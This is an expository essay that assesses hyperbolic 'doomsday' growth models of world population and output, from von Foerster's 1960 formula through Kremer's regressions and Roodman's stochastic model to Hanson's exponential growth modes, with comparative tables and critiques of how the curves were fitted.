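For thirty years the formula's predictions were too low. Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to the forecast date. MacEachern told Gibbs that the projections were relatively accurate until about 1993 and faltered after that. On the estimates used here, the population matched the formula's prediction around the end of 1993.

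In mid-1993 the formula was within 1% of the actual population because the two curves were crossing. The formula was growing at 3% a year, and the actual population at about half that rate. Johansen and Sornette list the dates at which the population reached each billion, which allow a comparison of average growth rates.

| Period | Actual population (billions) | Actual growth rate | Growth rate in the formula |
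|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1974 | 3 to 4 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1974–1987 | 4 to 5 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1987–1999 | 5 to 6 | 1.5% | 3.0% |

In the 1960s the population grew faster than the formula predicted. The growth rate peaked in 1963, three years after the paper came out, but the lead the population built up over the forecast in that decade hid the slowdown for about twenty years. By the late 1970s the growth rate was falling while the formula predicted that it would rise, yet the forecast of population size was still becoming more accurate.

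### Why growth slowed

Migration doesn't change the world total, so the world's growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate. For the population to stay on the hyperbola, that difference would have had to keep growing, reaching 3.8% of the population a year in 2000 and 15.5% in 2020. Women of childbearing age are about a quarter of the population, so even if nobody died, the 2020 rate would have required each of them to have a baby roughly every nineteen months.

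Instead, birth rates fell. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, puts today's global birth rate at roughly half its 1960 level. Von Foerster and colleagues had calculated that keeping the population constant would require halving the birth rate, to an average family of just over two children. The proposals they mentioned for doing this included legislation and heavy taxes on larger families. Population is still growing, at 0.84% a year, because death rates have fallen too and there are many people of childbearing age.

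Cohen says in Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". The equation indeed leaves no room for a voluntary decline, because its growth rate always rises with population. The economist Javier Birchenall also assessed the forecast in *Science* in 2026, in *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Birchenall's article recovers the modelling innovation of von Foerster's paper and covers both its successes and its eventual failure.

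Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, objects that Birchenall misses its humour. Von Foerster was a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. Rocha says he never expected a catastrophe in 2026, and thought that social, biological or ecological limits would produce a regulator to keep the population within bounds. In Rocha's view, the paper's larger point was that past data cannot predict a system that adapts.

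The 1960 paper supports part of this. It plainly does not forecast an infinite population, and it ends by proposing a control system, the "peoplo-stat". But people would have to build this system, with extraordinary difficulty, and the paper gives no date by which it would exist. The paper also says "with considerable confidence" that technology adequate to feed everyone would continue for at least three more generations. It is better read as a warning about what would follow without birth control than as a forecast that regulation would arrive. On either reading, the formula's failure after 1993 does not refute the views in the paper, but it does show that the formula is not a reliable guide to population beyond about thirty years.

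### Later fits and their dates

Johansen and Sornette later fitted the same kind of curve, a power law but with an added constant, to United Nations estimates from the year 0 to 1999. They got a blow-up date of 2078 and k = 1.9, almost twice the value from the 1960 fit. They call direct fits of this kind "highly degenerate", meaning that many combinations of constants fit almost equally well.

To estimate the date more precisely, they added an oscillation to the power law, with each wave towards the blow-up date lasting a little over a third as long as the one before. This reduced the typical error by a factor of almost four and gave a date of 2052 ± 10. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the new formula has seven constants and the data set has at most 19 points. They justify the oscillation by analogy with physical systems, such as materials about to break, but don't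 explain why the human population would oscillate in this way.

They also refitted the formula to shortened records. The date stayed between 2053 and 2059 when they left out the oldest points, but changed a great deal when they left out the newest.

| Last year of data | Fitted blow-up date | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 years |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 years |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 years |
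| 1998 | 2056 | 58 years |
| 1999 | 2062 | 62 years |

The predicted date moved later almost as fast as the calendar advanced, so the infinity stayed about sixty years away. If the law had continued to hold, the date would have stayed the same and the time left would have shrunk by about thirty years. The shift is what one would expect if growth had already departed from the curve and each new data point moved the fitted date later. Johansen and Sornette set the 1970 result aside as discrepant and considered the rest well constrained.

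They knew that growth had been slowing since 1970, and attributed the slowdown to friction and finite size, which round off the curve near any real singularity. Their example is a spinning coin, which speeds up as it settles and then stops abruptly. The coin's motion near the end follows from known physics, so one can calculate when friction should take over. They offer no such calculation for population, and almost any slowdown before 2052 would fit their explanation.

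Nielsen uses the reciprocal graph on data going back to 10,000 BC and finds three straight stretches, from 10,000 to 500 BC, from AD 500 to 1200 and from 1400 to 1950, with transitions between them. Dividing each line's intercept by its slope shows that the lines reach zero in about 103 BC, AD 2013 and AD 2037. Population therefore left the first hyperbola about four centuries before its blow-up date. A single line through the data from AD 500 to 2015 reaches zero in 2078, 41 years later than the line for 1400–1950, partly because its data include the recent slowdown.

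Nielsen concludes that growth was hyperbolic for 89% of the past 12,000 years and calls it remarkably stable. But his three lines have different slopes. Each additional billion people added 2.2 percentage points to the yearly growth rate in the first stretch, 0.34 in the second and 0.45 in the third. A size law with a fixed constant cannot produce those changes. He also chose the breaks by looking at the data, so some of the straightness comes from where he put them.

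The physicist Victor Yakovenko also plots reciprocals, in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, but finds a different history, with a single change of regime around 1693. Before it, the growth rate was a small constant plus a part proportional to population, and on that path the population would have become infinite in 3130. After it, the same formula with new constants gives an infinite population in 2030, and the part proportional to population is about four times as strong. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, whereas Nielsen says the Industrial Revolution had no effect on population growth. They used partly different historical estimates, but they also disagree because Nielsen starts a new, steeper line in 1400, so he needs no further change around 1700.

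### A peak in place of the infinity

Yakovenko then removes the infinity. On a hyperbola the reciprocal of the population is (T − t)/C, where C is the inverse of the constant a. He replaces the time left with a square root:

1/x = √((T − t)² + w²) / C.

When T is still centuries away, w has little effect and the path is almost the same as the old hyperbola. At T the square root reaches a minimum of w instead of zero, so the population peaks at C/w. With T = 2030, w = 32 years and C = 263 billion person-years, the peak is about 8.2 billion. The population then declines as a mirror image of its growth, to about 5.8 billion in 2062.

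This curve follows the data from 1700 to 2023 closely, but the forecast of a peak in 2030 depends heavily on the formula. The square root is smallest at T, the extrapolated blow-up date, so the formula always puts the peak there. Rounding off the hyperbola in another way can give a different forecast. In 1996 the physicist Sergey Kapitza applied a similar correction to the absolute increase instead of the reciprocal, and the population in his model levels off without declining. He expected the absolute increase to peak around 2007, but it had already peaked in 1990.

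The early evidence is against the 2030 peak. Between October 2024 and October 2025, Yakovenko's curve grows by 0.45%, while the United Nations figures show growth of 0.84%. The United Nations figure for October 2025, 8.25 billion, was also already above his maximum. He fitted World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the United Nations', so the sizes aren't exactly comparable, but a difference between data sets can't explain a growth rate nearly twice as high. In 2024 the United Nations projected that the population would peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko replies in advance that a delay of a decade or two would be tiny on the scale of human history, which is true, but allowing for such a delay gives up the precision that made the forecast interesting.

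He also rightly criticises the graph with two logarithmic axes as a poor way to find the blow-up date, but one piece of his evidence is mistaken. To show that the 2001 data already pointed to a simple hyperbola, he cites values of k close to 1 for three assumed dates. In Johansen and Sornette, those values are for an index of world share prices. Their power law gave k = 1.9 for population when the blow-up date was fitted too.

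A fourth growth law shows that curves describing the same recent data can give very different forecasts. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, borrow an equation from the physics of glass, in which the growth rate is an exponential function of size. Fitted to the decades from 1929 to 1978, the equation gives an infinite population as early as 2053. To fit the data from 1970 onwards, they need the opposite sign, so that the growth rate falls as population rises. Their curve for 1970–2023 gives 73.9 billion people in 2260, which they call unsustainable. Yakovenko's curve describes the same five decades, but in his forecast the population falls from 2030.

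| Fit | Period of the data | Growth law | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | AD 0–1958 | power law | 2027 |
| Johansen and Sornette | 0–1999 | power law plus a constant | 2078 |
| Johansen and Sornette | 0–1999 and shorter records | power law with oscillations | 2052 ± 10 |
| Nielsen | 10,000–500 BC | hyperbola | 103 BC |
| Nielsen | 500–1200 | hyperbola | 2013 |
| Nielsen | 1400–1950 | hyperbola | 2037 |
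| Nielsen | 500–2015 | hyperbola | 2078 |
| Yakovenko | 10,000 BC–1700 | constant plus a part proportional to size | 3130 |
| Yakovenko | 1700–2000 | constant plus a part proportional to size | 2030 |
| Zaccone and Trachenko | 1929–1978 | rate exponential in size | 2053 |

Fits that use twentieth-century data give dates from 2027 to 2078. Changing only the period moves Nielsen's date by 41 years, and adding the oscillation moves Johansen and Sornette's by more than 20 years. Both shifts are several times the 5.5-year error given in the 1960 paper.

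### Why a close fit is weak evidence

All these curves fit their data well, but a good fit is easier to get than it seems. Almost everyone alive in one year was also alive the year before, so the population in any year is close to the previous year's whatever the growth law. If a formula's growth rate is one percentage point too high, the size it gives is wrong by only 1% after a year and about 10% after ten. Neighbouring points also tend to have similar errors. A curve that is too low in 1800 will probably be too low in 1820, so 24 estimates along a smooth path amount to far fewer than 24 separate tests.

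The older figures are smooth partly because of how scholars produce them. No one counted the world's population in 1200. Johansen and Sornette note that the statistics for past centuries all come from some kind of regression model, which means a curve had already been fitted. A hyperbola's close fit to these figures may reflect the demographers' methods more than medieval births and deaths.

Nielsen has more confidence in the data, because independent estimates for the years between AD 400 and 1850 lie within 10% of their average. But scholars who start from the same sparse evidence can agree and still be wrong, and Nielsen notes that the two long compilations he relies on have virtually the same primary sources. The figures for antiquity have also changed. For the year 0, the 1960 formula gives 95 million people, less than a third of the 300 million in the United Nations data that Johansen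 and Sornette used forty years later.

The fits were also compared with weak alternatives. Johansen and Sornette, and separately Nielsen, show convincingly that an exponential curve cannot describe two thousand years of population, and then propose the power law or the hyperbola instead. That comparison establishes that growth accelerated, but it leaves out other accelerating laws, such as the double exponential. Calculating the growth rate for each period and plotting it against size is a harder test, because an error in the rate shows up at once instead of building up over decades. But errors in the sizes show up too. If two estimates a century apart are each uncertain by 10%, the yearly growth rate between them is uncertain by more than a tenth of a percentage point, which is as large as the growth rate itself for most of the Middle Ages.

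## Fitting the growth rate against size: Kremer and Roodman

A second way to test a size law is to calculate the growth rate between each pair of successive estimates and plot it against the size at the earlier date. In Kremer's data, for example, world population grew from 425 million in 1500 to 545 million in 1600, or by 0.25% a year. In 1960 it was 3.02 billion, and it grew by 2.02% a year over the next decade. The points would lie on a horizontal line if growth were exponential, and on a straight line through the origin if it were hyperbolic.

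This method doesn't need a blow-up date, so no one has to choose one that makes the points look straight. Each interval also starts from the size the quantity had actually reached.

### Kremer's regressions on world population

Kremer used least squares to fit a straight line relating the population growth rate to population size over 37 intervals from one million BC to 1990. Each additional billion people went with a growth rate 0.524 percentage points higher, with a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's random error) of 0.026. The intercept, which is the line's growth rate at zero population, was indistinguishable from zero, as a hyperbola requires. If technology had advanced at a pace unrelated to population, the slope would have been zero and the intercept positive. The slope is very close to von Hoerner's half a percentage point per billion.

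The intervals range from ten to 700,000 years. Random ups and downs tend to average out over a long interval, so Kremer repeated the regression with each interval weighted by its length. The slope was 0.504 and the intercept was again close to zero. Three other scholars' population estimates gave slopes of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.82, the last from only five intervals.

Kremer argues that random errors in the population figures bias the regression against the size law. If the estimate for one date is too low, the growth that follows looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow faster than they did.

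A straight-line fit sets the scale exponent, B, to 1. Kremer estimated B by fitting the growth rate to a constant plus a power of population, four times.

| Start of the last interval | Weighting | Scale exponent B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | by length of interval | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| 1960 | by length of interval | 1.22 | 0.11 |
| 1980 | equal | 1.43 | 0.12 |
| 1960 | equal | 0.91 | 0.10 |

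The samples that stop at 1960 leave out the two intervals in which falling fertility may already have slowed growth. Leaving them out raises the estimate under one weighting and lowers it under the other. The four estimates differ by up to half a unit, several times the standard error of any one of them. Kremer advises taking them "with a grain of salt", because many values of B fit almost equally well, and concludes only that B is about 1 or higher. Fits of size against time give a similar range. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) reports that such studies found k = 1/B between 0.7 and 1, which puts B between 1 and about 1.4.

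The differences in B matter for forecasts because the time left before blow-up is 1/(B × growth rate). A population growing at 2% a year would have 35 years left if B is 1.43 and 55 if it is 0.91.

### What the regressions leave unexplained

At the 1980 population of 4.45 billion, Kremer's line gives a growth rate of 2.3%, but over the next decade the population grew at 1.8%. His fuller model predicts a slowdown once people become rich enough to have fewer children, but the regression can't test that explanation because it doesn't include income.

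Neighbouring errors also tend to have the same sign. The Durbin–Watson statistic, which is near 2 when neighbouring errors are unrelated and falls towards zero when they tend to share a sign, is below 0.9 in the length-weighted regressions on the whole record. Kremer suspects a break around 200 BC, before which populations grew faster than the fitted line predicts. When he allows for both this break and one in 1970, the statistic for the years between them rises to 1.73.

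A slope of 0.524 points per billion people gives ancient growth rates that are far too low in proportion. In 3000 BC, when there were about 14 million people, it gives 0.007% a year, while the rate in Kremer's table is 0.066%, nine times as high. From 5000 to 500 BC, the rates in the table are four to nineteen times what the slope gives. This barely affects the least-squares fit, because an error of 0.06 percentage points is tiny beside errors of half a point in the twentieth century. Kremer suggests that the settlement of new land and biological evolution may have added to early growth. The same pattern would appear if B were below 1, since growth would then fall off less steeply at small sizes.

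In equally weighted regressions, the link between size and growth is also not significant in shorter samples that end between the decline of Rome and the year 1000, or in the three periods affected by the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. Kremer attributes this to noise in a small sample, and weighting the periods by their length removes the problem.

Kremer also tried replacing population with the date. The year itself explains almost nothing, but for some choices of its constant, an exponential function of the year explains growth well enough that population no longer adds anything. A growth rate that rises exponentially with time gives a double exponential, which never becomes infinite. Kremer sets this alternative aside because few obvious economic variables grew exponentially over such a long period. This is a reasonable economic argument, but the regressions can't distinguish a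 law with a blow-up date from one without, so the choice has to rest on theory.

### How shocks compound

Kremer's regression models average growth over an interval as a function of the starting size plus a random error. Over a long interval, the size changes a great deal. A hyperbolic quantity that starts out growing at 1% a year doubles in 50 years, so its average growth over that time is 1.39% a year. When Kremer used only intervals of about 200 years, the slope was 1.11, roughly twice the usual figure. He recognised that growth within the intervals was the cause, and reports that a version allowing for it gave results similar to the main regression.

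Random shocks within an interval are harder to deal with. Roodman supposes that the regression is exactly right for five-year intervals. Growth over ten years then takes two steps, and the second starts from the size the first produced. A good harvest or a useful invention in the first five years makes the economy larger, so it is expected to grow faster in the next five. The error over ten years therefore cannot simply be added to a formula based on the starting size. Kremer's regression adds it that way whether the interval is a decade or a millennium, so its assumptions about intervals of different lengths contradict each other.

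When random shocks compound, a few possible histories grow far beyond the typical one, so the range of possible sizes at a later date has a long upper tail. A method that adds a well-behaved error to a fixed curve will tend to understate how far history could have departed from that curve. Kremer noted that a model with explicit randomness would bring further complications, but he did not build one.

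### An equation with chance built in

Roodman's model applies to every instant, so that the behaviour over any interval, short or long, follows from one rule. He fits it mainly to gross world product, or GWP. With x for GWP, the rule is

dx = (s·x^(1+B) + δ·x)·dt + σ·x^(1+B/2)·dW.

The left side is the change in GWP over a very short time dt. The term s·x^(1+B) is the power law from the earlier sections, and here it stands for reinvestment, the part of output that people invest in producing more. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) gives a simple example of why this can speed growth up. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Twice the labour, capital and skills make twice the output, and the doubled technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times the output to invest,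 the next generation adds four units to each input, raising it from 2 to 6, so output becomes 6 times 6, or 36. Output grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

The second term, δ·x, is change at a constant percentage rate. Roodman expects δ to be negative because tools wear out, people die and knowledge is lost. With this depreciation and no shocks, an economy below a threshold size shrinks forever and one above it eventually blows up.

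The last term represents the shocks, where dW is a random step that averages zero and is independent of the steps at other moments. Positive and negative steps partly cancel, so their sum over a century is typically only ten times as large as over a year. The constant σ sets the size of the shocks. Dividing the equation by x shows that shocks to the growth rate are proportional to x^(B/2), the square root of x^B. When the economy is large enough that reinvestment produces four times the growth rate, shocks to the growth rate are only twice as large.

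Roodman chose this form for the shocks because it makes the equation solvable. The change of variable that solved the power law, from x to x^(−B), works here too. With shocks, x^(−B) fluctuates as it falls, rather than following a straight line, and the date on which it reaches zero is random. William Feller studied this kind of random process in 1951, and financial economists later adopted it. There is an exact formula for the probability of each value at each later date.

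The drawback of this convenience is that B now governs both the trend and the shocks. Roodman warns that the model may misjudge how random economic history has been. The model also has only one variable, so it can't represent the Malthusian link between population and income per head.

### Finding the constants by maximum likelihood

Roodman fits the model by maximum likelihood, choosing the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the observed history most probable. His series puts GWP at $190 billion in 1400 and $274 billion in 1500, in 1990 dollars. For any trial set of constants, the formula gives the probability density of GWP being $274 billion in 1500 given that it was $190 billion in 1400. The likelihood of the whole record is the product of these densities over every pair of neighbouring observations, and a computer searches for the constants that maximize it. The observations can be unevenly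 spaced because the formula accounts for the time between them.

GWP in the series is population multiplied by income per head. The population figures up to 1400 are the ones Kremer used. Income per head comes mainly from the economic historian Angus Maddison, with a subsistence level of $400 a year in 10,000 BC. For dates before 1500 where Maddison gives no figure, Roodman assumes that income rose and fell with population, although he notes that incomes in Europe probably rose after the Black Death. From 10,000 BC to AD 1, population grows by a factor of 42 and income per head by a factor of less than 1.2, so the growth in GWP over that period comes almost entirely from the population figures.

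To allow for the poor quality of old figures, Roodman gives the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones.

Roodman compared his maximum-likelihood estimator with Kremer's regression by simulation. He generated 10,000 artificial histories from his own fitted equation, in which B was 0.552, sampled each at the same relative spacing as the real data, and applied both methods. The regression's estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.136 and were on average 0.019 too high. The maximum-likelihood estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05 and no detectable bias. Maximum likelihood was bound to do better, as Roodman acknowledges, because his equation had produced the histories, but the simulation still shows the size of the difference. On a record this short, the regression's estimates vary nearly three times as much, but they are not badly biased.

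### Estimates for world output and population

Roodman fitted the equation to four versions of the GWP series. Two begin in one million BC and two in 10,000 BC. After 1950, two use every year and two use one observation per decade, plus 2019. The blow-up year in the table is a median, so under the fitted equation, GWP starting from its 2019 level has an even chance of becoming infinite before that year.

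| Start of data | Data after 1950 | B (standard error) | Median blow-up year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million BC | every year | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) |
| One million BC | every ten years | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) |
| 10,000 BC | every year | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) |
| 10,000 BC | every ten years | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) |

Roodman mildly prefers the last version. Starting in 10,000 BC avoids treating the time before language as part of the same process. Short-term swings, in which GWP departs from a trend and then returns, would lower the estimate of B, and using one observation per decade avoids this.

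With B at 0.55, GWP has to grow about 3.5-fold for its growth rate to double. In Roodman's preferred version, the chance that GWP never becomes infinite is less than one in 10^69, assuming the equation and its constants are right. Roodman also tested the model against a version with no reinvestment term, in which growth is exponential on average, and the test decisively rejected exponential growth. He did not run the same test against a double exponential, which also accelerates.

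The estimates hold up well against errors in the ancient data. Roodman cut the oldest figures to 37% of their value, with smaller cuts for later ones, and got a B of 0.49 and a median year of 2050. Raising them by matching factors gave a B of 0.62 and a median year of 2043. Each adjustment moves the figures in the same direction and keeps the general shape of the record, so this is a mild test of errors that vary from century to century.

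Where the data end matters more. With data that stop in 2000, the median blow-up year was 2031. Adding nineteen more years of data moved it to 2047, so the time from the end of the data to the blow-up shrank only from 31 years to 28. Johansen and Sornette's date for population also moved later as they added recent observations.

For population since 10,000 BC, Roodman's method gives a B of 0.56, about half of Kremer's 1.03, and a median blow-up year of 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. He attributes the late date to the fall in fertility. The regression's bias of 0.019 in the simulation is far too small to explain the gap in B. Roodman's data run to 2019 and so include more of the slowdown. The two methods also treat ancient errors differently. In Roodman's equation, shocks to a small population are small, so an error of 0.06 percentage points in 3000 BC is large, whereas it has little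 effect on Kremer's regression.

For the 14 million people of 3000 BC, Roodman's fitted formula gives growth of about 0.03% a year, half the rate in Kremer's table, while the straight line gives a ninth of the table's rate. For the 3 billion people of 1960, Roodman's formula gives about 0.7%, but the actual rate was 2%. A low B fits antiquity better and the twentieth century worse. No single power law fits both periods, which is why two methods that nearly agree on artificial data can disagree by a factor of two on the real record.

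Johansen and Sornette's direct fit of size against time gave k = 1.9, which corresponds to a B of 0.53, close to Roodman's. The choice between fitting sizes and fitting growth rates therefore doesn't determine whether B comes out near 1 or near 0.5.

Roodman's model fits income per head less well than it fits output. B is 1.70 for the world and 0.95 for France, which he uses to represent the most advanced economies. When he runs the fitted equations forward from 10,000 BC, the median path becomes infinite before 6600 BC in both cases. He had warned that the model suits output better, since income per head depends on several things that grow together.

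### Where the fit fails

Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of simulated histories that start in 10,000 BC. This test is easier to pass than it sounds, because the simulated histories differ so much that the middle fifth of them covers a wide range. In one, GWP becomes infinite by 3000 BC, and in others it is still finite in AD 5000. Roodman also chose the constants to fit the same GWP path that he compared the simulations with.

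A stricter test calculates each observation's percentile in the distribution the equation predicted from the previous observation. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each would be unrelated to the one before. In the preferred version their spread is acceptable, though Roodman notes that a sample of 35 may be too small to reveal a problem. But high percentiles tend to follow high ones and low percentiles low ones, and a pattern this strong would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

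To see which events the model failed to predict, Roodman refitted it at each date using only earlier data. When the model was fitted to data up to 1700, the GWP of 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecast distribution. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though each new fit included the previous unexpectedly high figure. Growth in the industrial revolution was thus faster than the earlier acceleration implied. In the fit to the full record, the percentiles have fallen with every observation since 1960. The forecasts made from earlier data alone were too high for all four observations since 1990.

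We can see this in growth rates by using the constants Roodman published. The table is rough arithmetic that doesn't appear in his paper. Its last column gives the growth rate from reinvestment and depreciation, given GWP at the start of the period.

| Period | GWP at the start (billions of 1990 dollars) | Actual growth rate | Rate from the fitted equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1600 | 274 | 0.24% | 0.32% |
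| 1820–1870 | 741 | 0.84% | 0.56% |
| 1870–1913 | 1,128 | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 1960–1970 | 8,407 | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| 1980–1990 | 20,026 | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 2000–2010 | 36,806 | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 53,704 | 3.5% | 6.0% |

For more than a century, the world economy grew faster than the equation predicted, and then it grew more slowly than predicted. Actual growth peaked in the 1960s, while the fitted rate kept rising with the size of the economy.

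The rule for the time left gives a similar result, again by rough arithmetic. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.6% a year. With B at 0.55, the time left is 1/(0.55 × 0.036), or about 50 years from 2019. The model's median is 28 years. For the rule to give 28 years, GWP would have to be growing at about 6.5% a year, and at the 2019 level the fitted equation in fact gives about 7%. (That rate alone would leave 25 years, and the random shocks push the median back by about three.)

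The gap arises because the predicted growth rate in the equation depends only on the size of the economy. The equation treats two decades of slow growth as a run of bad luck and predicts an immediate return to the rate that goes with the current size. The 50-year figure corrects the starting rate but is still based on growth accelerating again immediately, although the table shows no steady acceleration since the 1960s.

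With B at 0.55, the same law predicts that growth takes about 55 years to rise from 3% to 30% a year. Davidson observes that world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%, so a naive extrapolation reaches 30% within a few decades. Growth has not risen this way. In Roodman's series, it averaged more than 3% a year in the 1950s and was still 3.5% in the 2010s.

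Roodman's estimate of B also fits poorly with recent evidence on research. Under some simplifying assumptions, he converts B into a measure of how hard ideas are to find. He calculates that, over the long run, a given amount of research spending has added about the same amount to technology whatever the level of technology. For the United States from 1930 to 2015, the same measure implies that each doubling of technology cuts the gain from a given amount of spending to about an eighth. He concludes that ideas may have become harder to find recently, without any clear trend over the longer record. If so, a constant estimated from twelve thousand years of data may be a poor guide to the next thirty years.

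### Reading the predicted infinity

Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite. Like Johansen and Sornette, he takes the infinity as a sign of a change of regime, and he looks for something the model could safely leave out until then. One candidate is the time it takes to adopt real innovations. The equation treats innovation as an endless series of tiny steps that spread round the world instantly, which is a tolerable approximation at 1% growth a year but not at 1% an hour. This delay would keep output finite, though Roodman adds that it could still become "stupendously big".

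*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* gives a more specific reason why population growth would change regime. The growth time, 1/g, eventually becomes shorter than a human life, and the paper predicts that growth will leave the hyperbola at about that point. The argument is less persuasive for output, since factories and software can multiply faster than people.

Another reading is that growth will accelerate again, but not without limit. Roodman considers artificial intelligence the most plausible cause, because machines that plan and act as well as people would open up new kinds of production. If Davidson is right that the feedback between output and people broke around 1880, Roodman's equation projects infinite output in 2047 only for a world where that feedback is still intact. The equation could apply again if AI systems restored the feedback, but a fit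 to past GWP can't show when that might happen.

Growth could also use up the resources it depends on. Roodman simulated an economy with technology, capital, population and skills, and added a stock of natural resources that renews itself by 0.1% a year and shrinks as output rises. The renewal made the take-off happen about a thousand years earlier. As output soared, it used up the resources and then fell almost to zero. In a version without depletion, output became infinite. The simulation shows that a model with accelerating growth need not end in infinity, so infinite output alone is no reason to reject such models. Roodman hopes the simulation is unrealistic, and it is weak evidence about the actual future because the rate at which production uses up resources is fixed and people in the simulation can't respond to scarcity.

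Roodman sees both outcomes as forms of instability. Standard growth theory predicts a steady rate because it assumes that some inputs, usually technology and labour, grow at a steady rate for reasons outside the model. When Roodman lets every input depend on output, steady growth almost never occurs, and the economy either takes off or decays. He therefore regards 150 years of steady growth in rich countries as the anomaly to explain, and thinks it could be a pause lasting a century or so.

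Davidson agrees that most of the models economists use for long-range forecasts assume a steady growth rate, but argues that models like Jones's, in which ideas get harder to find, can explain it. These models fit the period since 1900 better than Roodman's equation does. They also predict that growth will slow as the number of researchers grows more slowly. Davidson considers both this slowdown and growth above 30% a year plausible before 2100.

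## Smooth acceleration or a succession of steady rates

Roodman's equation gives growth that is too slow for the century after 1820 and too fast for the decades since 1960. Both errors are predicted by a rival account of economic history, in which growth was roughly exponential for long stretches and changed speed only a few times, above all when people took up farming and when they industrialized. Cold Takes' blog post *A note on historical economic growth* divides the past into three phases, the last and by far the fastest of which began about 200 years ago. Hardly anyone disputes that, but people disagree over whether the modern phase continued an acceleration that had been under way for ten thousand years or replaced one steady rate with another.

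### Why a sum of exponentials speeds up and levels off

The simplest way to write down a succession of steady rates is to add up several quantities that each grow exponentially. Let x = x₁ + x₂ + …, where each part xᵢ grows at its own constant rate rᵢ, and let wᵢ = xᵢ/x be its share of the total. The absolute increase is r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + …, so dividing by x gives

g = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

The total grows at the average of the parts' rates, weighted by their shares. Fast parts gain share at the expense of slow ones, because each share grows at the difference between the part's rate and the total's:

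dwᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − g).

Differentiating g and substituting this in gives

dg/dt = Σ rᵢwᵢ(rᵢ − g) = Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − g)².

The two sums are equal because the differences rᵢ − g, weighted by share, add up to zero. The last expression is the variance of the rates, which is positive as long as the parts grow at different rates, so the total's growth rate keeps rising. But an average can't exceed its largest term, so the growth rate levels off at the rate of the fastest part, and there is no blow-up date. The mixture of population groups that produces an exact hyperbola has a blow-up date only because its groups' growth rates have no upper limit.

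A sum like this can still look hyperbolic for a while. Suppose the old part hardly grows and the new part grows at rate r. When the new part has share w, the total grows at w·r, and the ratio of dg/dt to g², which equals B under a power law, is (1 − w)/w. This ratio is 9 when the new part is a tenth of the total, 1 when it is half, and 0.11 when it is nine tenths. A record that stops when the new part is half the total therefore ends with the same ratio as a hyperbola with B = 1.

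The takeover is also gradual. To go from a tenth of the total to nine tenths, the new part must grow 81-fold relative to the old one, which takes a little over six of its own doublings. A part that doubles every 860 years would take about 5,500 years.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson was the first to model world output as a succession of steady growth rates. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) used 54 estimates of output going back to two million BC. Most came from De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), which multiplied Kremer's population figures by estimates of income per head. Hanson replaced the population figures before 10,000 BC with two newer estimates, ten thousand people in two million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC.

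He fitted the series first with a plain sum of four exponentials, and then with three exponentials and a variable speed for each takeover. To vary the speed, he replaced the sum x + y with (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution. With a = 1 this is the plain sum. A large a makes the switch abrupt, and an a near zero makes it very slow. The growth rate is still a weighted average of the exponentials' rates, so it can't exceed the fastest of them.

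| Mode | Doubling time, sum of four | Largest part from | Doubling time, three modes | Largest part from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson could not identify the 58-year mode with anything. It seems to be there because the change from farming to industry was slower than a plain sum of three modes allows. The three-mode version fits this slower change with an a of 0.094, compared with 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming. Hanson attributes the difference to farming having competed with hunting for land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other.

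He reports an average error of 1.8% for the sum of four, 1.7% for the three modes and 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which becomes infinite in 2004. These can't be typical errors in output itself. De Long's output falls by 9% between 1000 and 1300 while the fitted sum rises by about 28%, so the sum must be off by at least a sixth in one of those two years. If the percentages are averages of the squared errors in the logarithm of output, the typical error is about 13% for the sum and 32% for the hyperbola. The modes fit better than the hyperbola either way, but they have eight adjustable constants to its two.

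The growth rate of Hanson's fitted sum rises smoothly from 1500 to 1950. By rough arithmetic from his constants, it is 0.08% a year in 1000, 0.16% in 1500, 0.55% in 1700, 0.9% in 1800, 2.6% in 1900 and 4.5% in 2000, with a ceiling of 4.6%. The two accounts therefore describe nearly the same path between 1500 and 1950, and differ mainly over what happened before 1500 and what happens next.

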